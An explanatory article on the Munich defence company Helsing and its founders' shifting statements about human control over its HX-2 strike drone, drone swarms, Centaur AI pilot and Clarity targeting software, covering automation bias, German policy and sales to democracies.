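# Helsing's founders Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler on autonomy and human control in weapons

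## Helsing, its founders and the basic terms

Helsing is a defence company based in Munich that writes artificial-intelligence (AI) software for armed forces and builds drones. Its best-known drone is the HX-2, a strike drone, meaning it carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the company in March 2021. They have argued publicly that people must keep control over weapons, that democracies need their own military AI, and that large numbers of autonomous systems can deter an attack on Europe. They also sell these systems, so their claims need checking against what the products do.

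### The founders

Reil trained as a biologist at Oxford. In 2001 he co-founded NaturalMotion, a university spin-out that made animation software and later games. The American games company Zynga bought it for $527 million in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. Reil told Wired in 2023 that he had grown more and more concerned about open societies falling behind in key technologies, a remark that BeBeez reprinted.

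Scherf worked as a special representative in the German defence ministry from 2014 to 2016, according to *Gundbert Scherf*, a short biography from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. He was also a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he oversaw the aerospace and defence business. He and Reil are Helsing's co-chief executives.

Köhler is a machine-learning engineer. His earlier deep-learning company, Hellsicht, was founded in 2017 and became part of Helsing. Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) lists him as chief product officer (CPO), though journalists have sometimes also called him a co-chief executive.

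Reil and Scherf have made most of the founders' public statements about who controls a weapon, while Köhler talks about how the machines work. Helsing's press release launching the HX-2 on 2 December 2024 is typical. In it, Köhler praises a weapon that combines "mass, autonomy and precision", and Scherf gives the assurance of "full human control and oversight" (Helsing, 2024).

Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) reports that at Helsing's first press day, in July 2025, Köhler said public universities can no longer do AI research at the highest level because only companies such as Meta, Google and Tesla can pay for the data centres. In his view, European governments make this worse by spreading their money over many national favourites. He gave his fullest account of the HX-2 drone in a separate briefing, after the press had reported on German and British army tests of it. UAS Vision's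 *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* carries an English version of the briefing, which is mostly about engineering but also describes the point at which a person approves the attack.

### From software to aircraft

In its first years Helsing sold software for other firms' machines, including the Eurofighter and Saab's Gripen fighter. Its work in Ukraine began in November 2022. It moved into hardware later, and Scherf and Reil explained why at the 2025 press day. A traditional arms maker builds a complicated platform, such as a tank or a jet, and adds software to support it. Scherf and Reil want sensors and autonomy to produce the military effect instead, so that the platform can stay simple.

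Helsing's first strike drone was the HF-1, a fairly basic design that it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The HX-2 followed in December 2024. In June 2025 Helsing agreed to buy the aircraft maker Grob, and that September it presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft 11 metres long with a maximum take-off weight of four tonnes. The design study was complete by then, and Helsing was aiming for a first flight in 2027 and entry into service in 2029.

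Helsing expanded its range again on 26 October 2026, when it presented CONTRA, an air-defence system with two interceptor missiles for use against jet-powered attack drones and cruise missiles, as hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) reports. On 11 November it added Clarity, which hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes as a platform of AI agents for recognising and assigning targets.

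| Product | What it is |
|---|---|
| Altra | Software that links reconnaissance and strikes on land |
| Cirra | AI for electronic warfare |
| Centaur | AI pilot for combat aircraft |
| Lura | Software that analyses underwater sound |
| Clarity | Software for recognising and assigning targets |
| HF-1, HX-2 | Strike drones |
| SG-1 Fathom | Underwater glider for surveillance |
| CA-1 Europa | Uncrewed combat aircraft, in development |
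| CONTRA | Air-defence system with the interceptors AD-1 Inferno and AD-2 Ambush |

Private investors have paid for much of this. Prima Materia, Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment company, led the first round of €100 million in November 2021, and Ek now chairs Helsing. By June 2025 the company had raised nearly €1.4 billion, at a reported valuation of €12 billion (about $14 billion at the time). On 13 July 2026 it announced another $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, which made it the best-funded defence start-up in Europe, according to Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*. Coulter (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*, says Helsing expanded aggressively into hardware in the two years before that round.

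### The HX-2

The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, has X-shaped wings and electric motors, and flies up to 100 kilometres. Published figures for its payload and speed differ slightly. Janes, a defence publisher, reports a payload of 4 kilograms and a speed of 220 kilometres an hour, while Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* and heise online's *Swarm formation* both give 4.5 kilograms and 250 kilometres an hour.

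Many drones navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. The HX-2's onboard computer matches landmarks with stored maps, so the drone can work out its position without GPS. Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies objects. In the last phase of flight, tracking software can keep the drone on its target even if the data link to the ground station fails, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*.

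Köhler described in his briefing how Helsing trains what he regards as a software pilot. For roughly two years, the company wrecked about 30 drones a week. He estimates that calibrating such a system takes 3,000 to 4,000 flights, which would take years in the field, so Helsing uses data from the real flights to build a simulation and does most of the training there. Whether the drone hits depends on the last three seconds, when it is diving at high speed. The wind near the ground differs from the wind at 200 metres, and the target may be moving. The software has to correct for all of this within milliseconds.

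Accounts differ on how well the HX-2 copes with jamming. At the launch in 2024 Helsing advertised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black, whose crew flew the drone near Pokrovsk, told DW that it is vulnerable to electronic warfare like most drones, and Helsing told the broadcaster that it was still adapting the drone to Russian countermeasures. The two sides may partly mean different things, since the drone can navigate by landmarks without a radio signal, but an operator needs a working link to confirm a target. Army Recognition's *U.S. soldiers test Helsing HX-2 AI strike drone achieving 15 kills* lists decoys, camouflage and bad weather as other things that can still degrade performance. Results have been better in more controlled conditions. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und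 HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, successfully completed the HX-2's part of the "Hot Strike" test campaign in November 2026.

At the 2025 press day, journalists asked whether Helsing, with its drones, underwater gliders and fighter software, had lost its focus. Köhler answered that these products share much of their underlying technology. As an example, he said Helsing uses the same inference engine (the program that runs a trained AI model on new data) in its Eurofighter electronic-warfare project and on a small drone. This makes commercial sense, but it also means that it is hard to tell from the underlying technology how autonomous a weapon is. In the Eurofighter project the AI assesses threats such as enemy radars, while on a strike drone it can guide a warhead into a vehicle.

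### One attack on a tank

Military planners call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, fix, track, select, strike and assess. Suppose a tank is standing at the edge of a wood. A reconnaissance drone detects it (find), and the drone's crew work out its coordinates (fix). When the tank moves, they follow it (track). The tank, and not the tractor next to it, is then chosen as the target (select). A weapon hits it (strike), and somebody checks whether it is out of action (assess).

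The long-standing use of computers to help find and track targets causes little controversy. The international dispute is about selecting and attacking, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the critical functions, because the use of force against a particular target begins there. The other steps still affect these two. Black told DW that the HX-2 can identify targets independently but cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. Without human involvement, such a drone might select a burnt-out wreck.

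Three common terms describe where the person stands in all this, and the same tank can serve for each of them.

- **Human in the loop.** The drone flies to the wood, finds the tank and shows it to an operator. It attacks only after the operator has approved.
- **Human on the loop.** The drone finds the tank and attacks without waiting for approval. An operator supervises and can call the attack off.
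- **Human out of the loop.** The drone finds the tank and attacks it, and no person is supervising or able to intervene.

A drone with a human on the loop still counts as an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. If the operator fell asleep just after launch, the drone would still destroy a tank it had targeted, whereas a drone with a human in the loop would not attack without the operator's approval.

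Even specialists use these terms loosely, as they do with the HX-2 drone. According to UAS Vision, Helsing sees it as a weapon with an operator "on the loop". But in the procedure the same account describes, the operator is in the loop, because the drone waits for confirmation before it attacks. The drone first receives a target report with coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position. After the launch command, it flies to the area and locates the tank by itself. It attacks only after the operator confirms that this is the right target. Black described the same order of events to DW. Calibre Defence also uses the term "in the loop", while Army Recognition writes that the operator is in or on the loop.

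Perhaps "on the loop" refers to the short stretch after the confirmation, when the drone dives by itself and a person could at most break off the attack. It is less certain that a person always could. Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's land division and is not one of the founders, said in July 2025 that a drone that loses contact aborts, flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and needs a new human decision. But Calibre Defence describes a drone that can finish its approach with the link down. Both could be right if Brünjes meant the time before confirmation and the tracking software takes over afterwards, but neither account makes this clear.

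Köhler's plans would make the question harder. He told journalists that if a tank crew fires smoke grenades to hide the vehicle, a future version of the drone might break off and attack again once the smoke has cleared. By then, some time would have passed since the operator's confirmation, and a civilian car might have entered the area or the crew might be surrendering. In UAS Vision's account, Köhler did not say whether the operator would have to confirm again.

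### Sauer's functional definition

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, defines autonomy by which steps of the kill chain a weapon performs without a person, not by how intelligent it is. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself has autonomy in the critical functions, whether it runs on a neural network or a few lines of old code.

Under this definition, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have used against incoming missiles since about 1980, counts as autonomous even though it is crude by present standards, because in automatic mode it can pick out and fire at a target without the crew's approval. A program that analyses thousands of satellite images but leaves every decision on an attack to an officer is far more sophisticated and does not count. Some official definitions do depend on sophistication. British doctrine on uncrewed aircraft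 from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which no weapon of the time came close to doing. A government with such a definition can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy.

On the functional view, Helsing's advertising does not settle whether its products are autonomous weapons. The company describes the CA-1 as an aircraft for "fully autonomous operations", but the phrase does not specify whether a person or the software would select targets. An aircraft may take off, navigate and evade missiles on its own while a person selects every target. Brünjes conceded in 2025 that removing the human from the kill chain is technically possible, but said that Helsing had decided against it on moral grounds. The same HX-2 drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon system or not, depending on whether its software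 waits for the operator's confirmation.

One objection is that the definition is too broad, because it includes both a ship's last defence against a missile and a drone that hunts for people. This is a fair objection to banning everything the definition covers. It is a weaker objection to using the definition to identify which weapons need rules, because the rules can differ for a gun at sea and a drone over a town.

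A more serious difficulty is that selection may not happen at one clear moment. Suppose that targeting software proposes a vehicle and an officer approves it after two seconds, as they have forty times that day. On paper, a person has selected the target. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* acknowledges the problem and says that how well a person scrutinises an AI depends on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the screen and how reliable the AI seems. A list of functions records that the officer approved the attack, but not whether they had the time and information to refuse.

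## What the founders mean by human control

Helsing's founders have promised human control over their weapons since at least 2023, but what they mean by it has varied. In some statements they say a person approves every attack, while in others they say it is enough for a person to watch and be able to step in.

### From Reil's denial to "in or on the loop"

In July 2023 Reil told Wired that Helsing did not make autonomous weapons: "We make the opposite." The company sold software at the time and had no drone of its own. Reil also described pauses in the software that are meant to make operators reconsider what they are about to do. This differs from an approval button, which only records that the operator agreed.

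Scherf gave his assurance of full human control at the HX-2's launch in December 2024. Helsing's press release used neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop", and it also announced that single operators would control swarms of the drone. Helsing's Altra software merges the data from several drones. In Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024), Scherf said this gives operators "more time to make decisions" and makes them more precise and, "if needed, more lethal".

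Other coverage of the launch reported a narrower promise. According to New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone*, Helsing said that a person always keeps control of "critical decisions". heise online gives decisions about life and death as an example. Firing at a vehicle is clearly a critical decision. It is less clear whether the term covers earlier steps, such as the software's choice of which of three vehicles to show the operator.

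The first datable use of "on the loop" for the HX-2 is in a company profile from about May 2025 by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. It describes a human operator as "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". The wording is Helsing's own, since Prus quotes it directly from the company in *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project*. It may date back to the HX-2's launch, because New Atlas paraphrased a very similar sentence in December 2024. MilitaryLeak (2025) repeated the phrase on 14 July 2025 and Meta-Defense (2025) on 10 November.

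The "or" makes this a weak promise, because Helsing could keep it while selling an HX-2 that selects and attacks targets by itself under supervision.

### The July 2025 press day

Brünjes, who is not a founder, spoke more openly about control at the company's press day than either chief executive. In a heated discussion described by Resilience Media, he said that a human has to approve each attack and that Helsing therefore has to leave more room between finding a target and deciding on it. He had seen targets close to kindergartens and civilian traffic near the Ukrainian front, and he wanted a human to decide in such places. According to Janes, he said this was also why Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition. That may have changed, because the Ukrainian pilot Black later told DW that the drone can identify targets independently.

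Brünjes then made an exception for a full-scale war with Russia or China. If the other side ignored such moral limits, he said, the West might lose because it could not match the enemy's capabilities. He thought people should be aware of the ethical questions but could not lose a war over them.

His kindergarten example would apply equally in a war on NATO's eastern flank, because people live in Narva and Vilnius too. But waiting for a human decision would be a greater military disadvantage there. A drone that needs approval is slower, and the enemy can stop it by jamming the link before the operator answers. This is a serious argument, but Köhler presented the HX-2 at its launch as a shield against invasion, so the exception would cover the war for which Helsing wants to sell the drone to NATO countries.

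Neither Resilience Media nor *Combat AI from Europe*, an account of the same day by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, reports that any founder endorsed or rejected the exception. Scherf complained to the journalists that Europeans discuss military AI almost entirely in terms of risk, and said that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness".

### Reil, Scherf and the Clarity platform

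Reil himself used the newer term in autumn 2025, when he told Bloomberg that the human would be "on the loop" in mass deployments. *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025) reports that he attended Bloomberg's technology summit in London on 21 October. His remark is hard to reconcile with his 2023 denial, since a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

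Scherf sounded stricter in February 2026, when the German parliament had not yet approved the purchase of the HX-2. "We do not build autonomous killer machines," he told Der Spiegel, as translated in osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO’s Eastern Flank*. He added that no machine makes a decision for itself. He said the AI automates reconnaissance, so soldiers no longer have to go through the pictures one by one and have more time for human decisions.

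That is a fair description of Altra, but it omits that the HX-2's software also finds the reported target on arrival and steers the warhead into it. Scherf's assurance is consistent with Reil's remark about mass deployments only if supervising a group of drones counts as making each decision.

Helsing's representatives stressed the stricter version again at the Enforce Tac trade fair in early 2026, where they showed a training simulator for HX-2 operators. Barone (2026), in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, reports that they spoke of human-in-the-loop control and of training operators to know AI's limits as well as its strengths. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* also describes a human in the loop for all strike decisions. This version omits the "or", but it is unclear from Helsing's statements whether the company changed its policy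 or only its wording.

At the launch of the targeting software Clarity in November 2026, Scherf said that autonomous systems were becoming more important, so it was necessary "to connect what is seen to what is struck". Stanciuc (2026) describes how the software works in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*. Hundreds of AI agents search sensor data, open sources, written reports and a unit's existing systems for military equipment and positions, and show what they find to an operator. The operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises each hand-off to a weapon. The software then prepares the information the weapon needs. It nominates a target only if independent sources agree, its confidence is high and an operator confirms, and it records every decision with the name of the person who made it.

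This is the most detailed account of human control that Helsing has given, but it describes an intended procedure. The company did not say whether any armed force uses Clarity yet.

### A jammed drone

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link to an HX-2 on its way to a tank. In *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, Rozouvan inferred from the company's launch information that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets. If it did all this alone, it would perform both critical functions, and nobody could stop it. Under Brünjes's abort rule, the drone would instead turn back and wait for a new human decision.

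Ukrinform's report resolves most of the contradiction by distinguishing between a link that fails before the operator authorises the strike and one that fails afterwards. If it fails before, the drone returns, and the operator can reassess the situation or choose another target. If it fails afterwards, the drone carries on and strikes. In that case a person has selected the target, but the machine carries out the attack and nobody can call it off.

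To finish the attack on its own, the drone must recognise the same tank again. Helsing's software compares the time, coordinates, direction of movement and the target's appearance, and the company says this works with 99.9% accuracy. Ukrinform does not report what conditions the figure applies to, and smoke, decoys or a column of identical vehicles would presumably make the task harder.

The abort rule is also a choice that Helsing could reverse. Ukrinform asked Brünjes whether a drone that had lost its signal could find and strike a target by itself. "Technically, yes," he answered, but Helsing was not implementing this for Ukrainian forces "at this time". The launch material therefore seems to describe what the drone can do, while Brünjes described what Helsing allowed it to do in Ukraine. Armed forces have a strong reason to want the rule changed, because as long as drones without approval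 to strike turn back, an enemy can protect a tank by jamming the area around it.

### One operator and a swarm

According to Ukrinform, Altra lets one operator control dozens of drones as a coordinated swarm. In September 2025 Helsing agreed to combine Altra with the command software of the Danish company Systematic. Helsing promised customers "quicker decisions" and precision strikes in large numbers. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Scherf calling the partnership a statement that Europe can do this itself. According to Janes, Scherf wanted fewer operators and more drones. The AI draws up plans for the swarm, and the operator can take over a single drone or designate a target from the ground station.

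If the operator designates every target, a person still selects the targets and the drones only attack them, but the operator may have little time for each decision. If thirty drones each find a possible target within the same five minutes, the operator has ten seconds for each, including the time it takes to look away from the last one. The drones could circle and wait, but they would use up their batteries and might lose the advantage of surprise.

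The operator could also approve a whole group at once, such as all tanks in a certain field. The operator would then set the limits, but the software would do much of the selection by deciding which objects in the field are tanks. With a human on the loop, as Reil suggested for mass deployments, the drones would select and attack targets unless the operator objected. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target would also have only ten seconds to veto it, and the drones would attack if the veto didn't come in time.

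Jamming makes this worse. A drone with a human in the loop does not attack if its link fails before approval, but one with a human on the loop can still attack after its link fails, and the supervisor can no longer stop it. The human is then in practice out of the loop. Helsing could extend the abort rule to swarms, but they would lose much of the resistance to jamming that the company advertises.

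Franz-Stefan Gady of the International Institute for Strategic Studies doubted in December 2024 that swarms were close to working in this way. He told Bloomberg that they still needed many soldiers and were difficult to coordinate, and he saw them as an "auxiliary tool" for Ukraine. If several soldiers run a swarm, each has more time per target. But the partnership with Systematic aims to have fewer soldiers run each swarm, and Helsing's customers are short of soldiers.

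### Centaur in air combat

In mid-2025 Helsing's AI pilot Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea against a second Gripen with a human pilot, in a test with the Swedish manufacturer Saab. Ukrinform writes that after the pilot in the first aircraft switched Centaur on, the AI made all decisions about manoeuvres and engaging the target. By this account, Centaur carried out the attack, at least in simulated form, and the pilot was on the loop. But the results are classified, and this reporter's summary does not establish whether the pilot would have had to release a real missile.

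At the press day, journalists watched Centaur fly two simulated jets against two experienced human pilots. The pilots fired all six of their missiles and missed. Resilience Media describes a Centaur jet turning away from a missile at the last moment. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads Helsing's air division, said that only an AI could calculate such a late turn.

Her example of evading a missile is good evidence for letting software fly the aircraft. Firing a missile, unlike evading one, is a critical function, and it does not always require the same speed. Helsing told the journalists that these engagements happen at distances of up to 100 kilometres, so a person may often have time to approve a shot while Centaur handles the manoeuvres. Helsing could keep the promise of human control in air combat if it kept these two tasks separate.

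Human control will be harder without a pilot on board. Lingemann hopes to put Centaur into hundreds or thousands of uncrewed aircraft, and Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) shows Reil promoting the CA-1 Europa as an autonomous fighter. Approval would have to travel over a radio link that an enemy can jam. A supervisor on the ground might also find Centaur hard to follow. It trains against copies of itself, collecting the equivalent of a million flight hours in 72 hours, and it does not keep to the standard NATO tactics that human pilots learn.

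### Automation bias

Even where a person approves every attack, the approval may not mean much. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, has warned that there will be pressure to connect software like Helsing's directly to weapons. The defence scholar Benjamin Jensen worries that soldiers may rely on a system in situations where they should not. Since Reil's denial in 2023, Helsing has built its own strike drones and a platform that passes targets to weapons. The connection Lin worried about therefore now exists, although an operator must still approve each attack.

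Jensen worries that this approval may be worth nothing. Helsing partly concedes the point on its ethics page. Of the factors it names there, the perceived reliability of the AI is the most awkward for the company, because good software makes the problem worse. Suppose a system proposes the right target 99 times out of 100. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right just as often and will have little reason to start looking, even though the hundredth target may be a school bus.

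Reil's pauses would help because they slow down an operator who has stopped thinking, but they conflict with what Helsing's customers want. The British Army uses Altra and the HX-2 in ASGARD, a project to speed up its targeting. Prus quotes the Army's chief, General Roly Walker, saying that ASGARD "exponentially reduces the time to see, decide, and strike".

Scherf answers that the AI saves time on the search and so leaves more for the decision. If software cuts a ten-minute search to one minute, a commander can give the other nine minutes to the operator or strike nine minutes earlier. Striking earlier will be tempting in a fight against an enemy who is doing the same.

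Clarity's safeguards address part of the problem. Checking that independent sources agree should catch some errors before an operator sees them, but the platform's agents all share one evidence base, so a false report in it could mislead many of them at once. The record of names makes it possible to hold someone responsible afterwards, but it does not show whether that person had time to check. An army could test whether operators have time to check by recording how long they look at each target and how many planted errors they catch in exercises, and the results would be better evidence of human control than any of the founders' assurances.

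### Germany's AI concept and the UN talks

The government of Germany, where Helsing is based, has loosened its own position on human control. In 2020 it told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The Bundeswehr's new AI concept (Eckert, *Autonome Waffen*, September 2026) instead commits Germany to context-appropriate human judgement and control, meaning that the control required depends on the situation. The concept also distinguishes human control from human interaction, so a weapon can count as under human control while nobody is operating it.

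The defence ministry gave Eckert two examples of force that could be used without further human interaction. In the first, a ship's defence system fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself after a person has released it. Navies have long used weapons this way, and the crew may have only seconds to react. The second is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue soldiers who are cut off. This goes much further, because the fire falls on places where people are, and some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ministry insisted that the decision to use military force stays with humans, but it would not say which steps of the kill chain a person must decide.

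Brünjes's rule for Ukraine is stricter than this, since it requires a human to sign off each attack. Scherf's assurance that no machine decides is also stricter, if he meant individual attacks. Reil's human on the loop would fit the German concept more easily, at least in some situations. Calibre Defence wrote in 2025 that Helsing left the decision to attack with people because of its own commitment and because Western armed forces demanded a human in the loop. If Germany no longer demands this in every case, keeping the decision with people depends more on Helsing's commitment, which a customer may ask it to relax.

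International rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus. Sauer thought an agreement there had become unlikely even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. For years the central term in the debate was meaningful human control, which the University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* describes as reassuring to the public but often vague. Eckert reports that Germany argued at the recent talks that a human does not need permanent, direct control. Context-appropriate control may be easier for governments to accept than a human in the loop, since each can judge the context for itself.

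## Why the founders say democracies must build these weapons

Helsing's slogan is AI "to serve", or in other versions "to protect", democracies. It condenses an argument that the founders and the company's website have made in pieces since 2021:

1. Open societies are under threat and have to defend themselves.
2. Defence now depends on software and AI.
3. Whoever develops this technology makes ethical choices in the process, so a democracy that leaves the work to others also leaves them those choices.
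4. Engineers in democracies should therefore develop it themselves.

Scherf told journalists in July 2025 that the founders already believed Europe's democracies were under attack when they first met in 2020, Ukrinform reports. Few European governments would disagree since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the threat alone does not determine which weapons they should buy.

Helsing says on its website that "defence has become a software problem". This goes too far, because Ukraine has relied heavily on artillery and on cheap drones that pilots steer by hand. In a December 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC, Reil mentioned that Ukraine was reportedly building 1.5 million of these drones a year, according to Recall's summary, *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024). Helsing's claim is more convincing where the enemy jams the pilot's link to the drone.

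At a conference in October 2025, Reil said Europe should develop systems it controls, including "the ethics side of it" and the degree of autonomy it will accept, according to Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025). A government that buys a closed foreign system may not be able to inspect or change a feature such as the HX-2's abort rule. Wolfgang Koch, a professor who works on the ethics of a planned European air combat system, makes a similar argument in Ethics and Armed Forces' *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*.

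A German company can keep its code closed and a foreign one can open it under contract, so the government's ability to audit and alter the software matters more than the company's nationality. Helsing promises technology that is "understandable, transparent and auditable", and the argument depends on governments getting that access.

Democracies could also try to limit such weapons by treaty. Reil answered on 20VC that adversaries may take ethical shortcuts, so democracies need a technological lead to make up for their restraint. His worry is reasonable, but democracies can lose their lead, and Brünjes has already said that a full-scale war might justify giving up some of the restraint.

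### The Google protest

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, at least a dozen resigned and Google eventually withdrew, according to Coulter (2025) in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*. Reil did not understand the decision. Contrary Research quotes him as saying that people who want to live in free societies must be able to protect them, and asking who would do this work if Google's best engineers would not.

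Other companies did it, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became Maven's main software supplier. In November 2026, Resilience Media described Helsing's Clarity as a competitor to it. Reil was right that one company's refusal would not stop military AI, but he need not have worried that nobody would build it.

The protesters may still have supported defending democracy. An engineer can want Ukraine to have strike drones but refuse to write targeting software because they cannot choose who will use it later or against whom. Helsing responds to that concern with its sales policy.

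### European resources and sovereign targeting

The founders also argue that Europe cannot count on American help. Reil said on 20VC that the US may become less able and less willing to protect Europe. Without this claim, their argument would be consistent with Germany buying from Palantir, because the US is a democracy with its own military AI companies.

Scherf applies this to targeting above all. At the July 2025 press day, he said Europe must be able to detect targets from space in almost real time and pass them to its forces on land, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025). His point is supported by what happened in March 2025, when the US suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. This showed that an army can own its weapons and still depend on another country to find targets for them.

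In February 2026 Scherf told Der Spiegel that Europe should be able to defend NATO's eastern flank with European weapons alone, as far as possible. He found it absurd that an American product is often easier to buy than a European one, as osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front* reports.

Köhler said in 2025 that if Europe funds one small company for drone autonomy and another for underwater sensors, they will look competitive for a couple of years before an American company with 10 to 1,000 times the resources wipes them out. Reil put the cost of competing at "a couple of billion" and said Europe could never catch up if it waited five to seven years. He later told Bloomberg that 80% of Europe's defence start-ups would probably not survive.

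Training advanced AI is expensive enough to make this plausible, though a large, well-funded company would also be expected to say it. A government with only one supplier of targeting software cannot easily threaten to switch. Germany may be moving in this direction. In June 2026 it was preparing to give Helsing a €580 million contract for software, salvaged from the failed European fighter project FCAS, that links aircraft and other forces, according to *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026).

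Helsing itself has American investors. Reil said in July 2025 that EU investors owned 80% of the company, but that was before American investors took part in its 2026 funding round. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Helsing, said in October 2025 that Europe still needs the US for systems such as the Patriot and the F-35. She also warned about Europe's dependence on China for drone manufacturing.

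### Which countries count as democracies

Helsing says it sells only to democracies. It chooses them using "quantitative and qualitative guidelines", which its ethics page does not include. According to Recall, Reil said on 20VC that Helsing starts with The Economist's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Countries at the top and bottom are easy to decide. For those in the middle, Helsing also considers changes of government, membership of democratic alliances and the effect of a sale on other democracies.

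Helsing has an ethics council and holds regular workshops in which employees discuss hard cases. Reil gave the software for strike drones as an example. Staff can object there before a decision, but the founders decide which countries may buy from Helsing, as Contrary Research reports.

Ukraine shows why the index cannot determine which countries Helsing should arm. The index classes Ukraine as a "hybrid regime", a category below "flawed democracy", and Ukraine has held no national elections since 2022 because of martial law. Most people who accept Helsing's argument would still want the company to arm Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion. If so, the rule covers democracies and any other state whose defence helps them, which might include an autocracy that feels threatened by Russia or China.

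In 2023 Wired asked Helsing about Poland and Hungary and got no answer. Both were EU and NATO members that the index classed as flawed democracies. Poland's government had spent years in dispute with the EU over the independence of its courts, and the European Parliament had declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a full democracy.

Poland and Hungary were very different strategically. Poland borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, so the eastern flank is hard to defend without it. Hungary's government was friendly with Moscow, which raised the risk that military technology would leak. If Helsing had sold to Poland and refused Hungary, it might have had good reasons, but they would have been mainly about security. Polish voters changed their government later that year, which shows how quickly an assessment of a country can go out of date.

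How a country chooses its government is also a poor guide to how it fights. On 20VC, Reil cited Israel as an example of how judgements change, since much of the world supported it at first and then turned against its conduct in Gaza. An index of elections and civil liberties would not have shown that change.

### A customer that stops being democratic

Suppose a democracy buys 5,000 HX-2 drones, and two years later its government takes over the courts and cancels an election. Helsing could not take the drones back, but it could stop updating their software. That would matter against a strong enemy, because conditions at the front change quickly, about every two weeks in Ukraine according to what Brünjes told Ukrinform. But a government that turned the drones on its own people would probably face little jamming, so the old software might be good enough.

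Helsing could add a remote shutoff to the drones, but this would undermine its case for sovereignty, since few armies want a weapon that a foreign company can switch off. Helsing also promotes what it calls resilience factories, which are meant to let countries build drones with local workers and suppliers, and a customer that can do this is harder for Helsing to cut off.

Governments provide a separate check by licensing arms exports. EU members follow common rules, which the Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) explains. The rules require governments to consider human rights in the receiving country and the risk that weapons will end up elsewhere, but do not limit sales to democracies. Reil has said companies must go further than export law.

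Outsiders cannot easily check whether Helsing does so. The company says its internal ethics processes must be "transparent and standardised", but outsiders cannot compare its sales with guidelines they have not seen. Voluntary promises are also easy to change. Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* (2023) makes this point about Palantir. The company says it has never done business in Russia, but it could in future unless a contract rules it out. The think tank considers even such contracts an unreliable, case-by-case solution. Helsing could make its rule easier to check by publishing the criteria and the number of countries it has turned down.

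### Face recognition

Scherf said in 2023 that Helsing would never do face recognition. Unlike the sales policy, this promise limits what the software does, whoever buys it. It would rule out a drone that searches a crowd for a particular face.

It would not rule out attacks on people. A drone can detect a human figure without identifying the person, and it can also find a particular person indirectly. The HX-2's software can recognise the same vehicle again, so in principle it could follow a car that a wanted person is known to drive. Helsing's underwater software, Lura, can similarly tell ships apart by their sound. A promise not to identify or target individuals would cover these cases, but an arms company would find it much harder to make.

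### Are the strikes more precise?

The founders also argue that AI can make war less indiscriminate. Scherf told Der Spiegel in February 2026 that AI reconnaissance allows more precise targeting than people achieve under pressure, and that traditional artillery is "comparatively 'blind'", in osna.fm's translation. He has a point about the weapons themselves, since an unguided shell can land far from where the crew aimed it, while a strike drone can correct its course until it hits.

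But finding a target and hitting it are separate tasks. Artillery crews can use drone pictures to correct their fire, and a component of Helsing's own Altra software helps them do so. Better reconnaissance should therefore make artillery more precise too, so a fair test would compare the HX-2 with artillery that has the same reconnaissance.

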